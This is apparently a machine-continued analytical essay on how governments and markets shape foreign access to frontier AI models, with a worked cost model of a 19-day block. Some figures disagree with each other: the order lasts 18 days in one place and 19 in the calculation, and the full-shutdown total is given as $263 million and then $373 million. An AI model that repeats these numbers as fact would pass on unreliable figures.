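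Language can add to the price. Models usually split text into more tokens if its language was rare in their training data. If a sentence takes twice as many tokens in Amharic as in English, a customer writing in Amharic pays twice as much for it. The answer may also be worse, because the model was trained on less Amharic text.

A customer's own government can delay access through local law. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after its launch in the United States and Britain, because Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy first. EU residents got access to Claude's website in May 2024, ten months after Americans. In the model, European rules raise the cost of serving customers, so a company may serve easier markets first.

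Cloud companies also have some influence over who gets access. Reuters calculates that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of every dollar. A hospital that buys all its software through one of them may struggle to use a model that the cloud company does not offer in the hospital's region.

Export controls on chips can also restrict access without mentioning models or their users. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that such controls "could limit where we or our partners are able to build data centers". Anthropic adds that they could constrain its international expansion or raise its costs. If service is slower or a launch comes later as a result, a customer in Jakarta might take it for an ordinary commercial decision, although a government caused it.

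### Did customers move to rivals?

Some companies switched to Chinese open-weight models during the June shutdown, but it is much less clear whether the order caused a lasting change. Sacra reports that in the week ending 18 August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ninth on OpenRouter, where Chinese models account for most of the traffic. One week's ranking can't show what changed after June, and OpenRouter warns that token counts are a poor guide to the number of users or their spending.

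Even a clear rise in Chinese models' share between May and July could have several causes. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 four days into the shutdown, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Customers were already worried about the cost of AI. Ten days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" from their investments.

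Many users of Chinese models are also American. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and American hosting companies offer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States, according to Sacra. American use adds to the total for Chinese models even though no foreign customer has switched. A German manufacturer that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own machines would not appear in OpenRouter's figures.

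Comparing foreign and American customers would be more informative. Both lost Fable 5 on the same evening, but foreign customers had more reason to fear that the next order would apply only to them. If Chinese models' share of use rose from 30% in May to 40% in July among foreign customers, and from 30% to 38% among Americans, the order would explain at most about two of the ten points abroad, because new launches and lower prices should affect both groups. The comparison would be imperfect because some American companies are worried too. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026) point out that a multinational team may be able to use a tool in the United States but not share it with foreign colleagues.

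Anthropic's revenue gives only indirect evidence. It rose by 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, and by 47% in the third, to $17 billion. The timing of the order doesn't fit this slowdown well. All 18 days of the order fell in the second quarter, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the first day of the third. Lost sales during the shutdown would have reduced growth in the second quarter and made growth in the third look faster. The order could have slowed growth in the third quarter only if customers stayed away after the shutdown ended.

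The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions other explanations for the slowdown: dislike of several of Anthropic's Opus models, the rule that lets the company keep Fable customers' data, a strong competing model from OpenAI, and a claimed drop in demand over the summer. New prices and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise third-quarter growth only from 47% to 52%, so lower prices explain little of the change. A shortage of computing power may matter more, since a company can't keep doubling its sales without chips to serve new customers.

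Other figures suggest that customers did not leave in large numbers. Sacra reports that signed contracts for future service rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. But these figures do not separate foreign customers from American ones, so growth in the United States would hide the loss of a German bank, for example. The fall in the foreign share of revenue since 2025 could reflect such departures or faster growth in the United States. The foreign share for the third quarter alone would be a better indication of whether foreign customers left.

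Anthropic's customers can leave easily. Reuters reports that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, and Sacra says companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models appear. This ease of switching also makes a permanent loss less likely, because a customer who left in June could return for a better model in September.

### What a block costs

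Imagine a model that earns $10 million a day, 40% of it abroad. The government blocks foreign access for 19 days, roughly the time between Anthropic's shutdown on the evening of 12 June and Fable 5's return. If the developer can identify its foreign users and block only them, it loses

$10 million × 40% × 19 = $76 million.

If it has to shut the model down for everyone, it loses

$10 million × 19 = $190 million.

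Being unable to tell the two groups apart costs the developer the $114 million difference. A developer that expects one such order would be willing to spend up to that much on checking nationality. This limit doesn't account for the customers the checks would annoy.

Some customers may not return. If 5% of the foreign business leaves for a year after the block, the developer loses another

$10 million × 40% × 5% × 365 = $73 million.

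Losing 5% of foreign customers for a year therefore costs almost as much as losing all of them for 19 days. The total cost is $149 million for a foreign-only block and $263 million for a full shutdown. If 5% of American business also left after a full shutdown, that would add about $110 million.

| Loss, in millions of dollars | Foreign-only block | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sales during the 19 days | 76 | 190 |
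| 5% of foreign business gone for a year | 73 | 73 |
| 5% of American business gone for a year | 0 | 110 |
| Total | 149 | 373 |

These figures are for lost revenue, and the loss of profit would be smaller. A blocked customer may use one of the developer's older models instead, as Anthropic's customers could in June. A developer short of chips can also sell the freed capacity to someone else. If Americans on a waiting list bought half of what foreigners had been using, at the same price, the foreign-only block would cost $38 million in sales rather than $76 million. The chip shortage would reduce the company's loss from a foreign-only block, but the foreign hospital would still be without the model.

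Anthropic has not said how much Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earned before the shutdown, so nobody outside the company can do the same calculation for June. Its foreign revenue from all models averaged about $36 million a day in the first nine months of the year, or $680 million over 19 days. It probably lost a small fraction of that in foreign sales, because the order covered only two models, both three days old.

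### When governments prevail

Government policy and commercial interests align most clearly in China's treatment of hosted models. The companies want foreign customers, and the government can let them sell answers without giving up the technology. The state-affiliated account Yuyuantantian said AI companies could continue "their commercialisation efforts as usual", according to The Business Times. Because the two sides' interests align, this case provides little evidence of what would happen if the ministry wanted to stop a popular service.

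Directives override a company's preference most reliably when one company runs the service and the government can punish it. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken off the market by threatening civil and criminal penalties, without having to win the argument about the jailbreak. China's regulators went further with Manus by undoing a sale that had already closed.

A restriction is harder to keep in place than to impose, because its benefit shrinks as defenders repair their software and rival models catch up, while the lost sales and complaints from allies continue. In the invented example, a foreign-only block costs the developer $4 million in sales every day. If the block prevents $10 million of expected damage on the first day and $1 million less on each day after that, then from the eighth day on it prevents less damage than the developer loses in sales. The government may ignore that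 cost for a while, but weaker American companies and less trust abroad hurt the government too.

The American interventions of 2026 mostly followed this pattern. Anthropic expanded Glasswing about five weeks after officials objected, and the order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 was also short, since a GPT-5.6 model ranked third in usage on OpenRouter by August. In each case officials changed the timing, and wider access followed within weeks. But companies made concessions to get it, such as Anthropic's promise to give officials early access to future models.

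For most foreign customers, the market decides more than the government does. They kept access to older frontier models throughout the June shutdown, and what they use depends mainly on price, available computing power and the developer's own rules. Governments have had the most influence over the newest models, especially those good at finding software flaws, and over who gets them first.

For those models, a delay can amount to a refusal. When ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic already had a newer version that the agency would not receive. If each new model takes five months to reach an ally and its successor comes out after three, the ally will always be at least one model behind, even if no one refuses it access.
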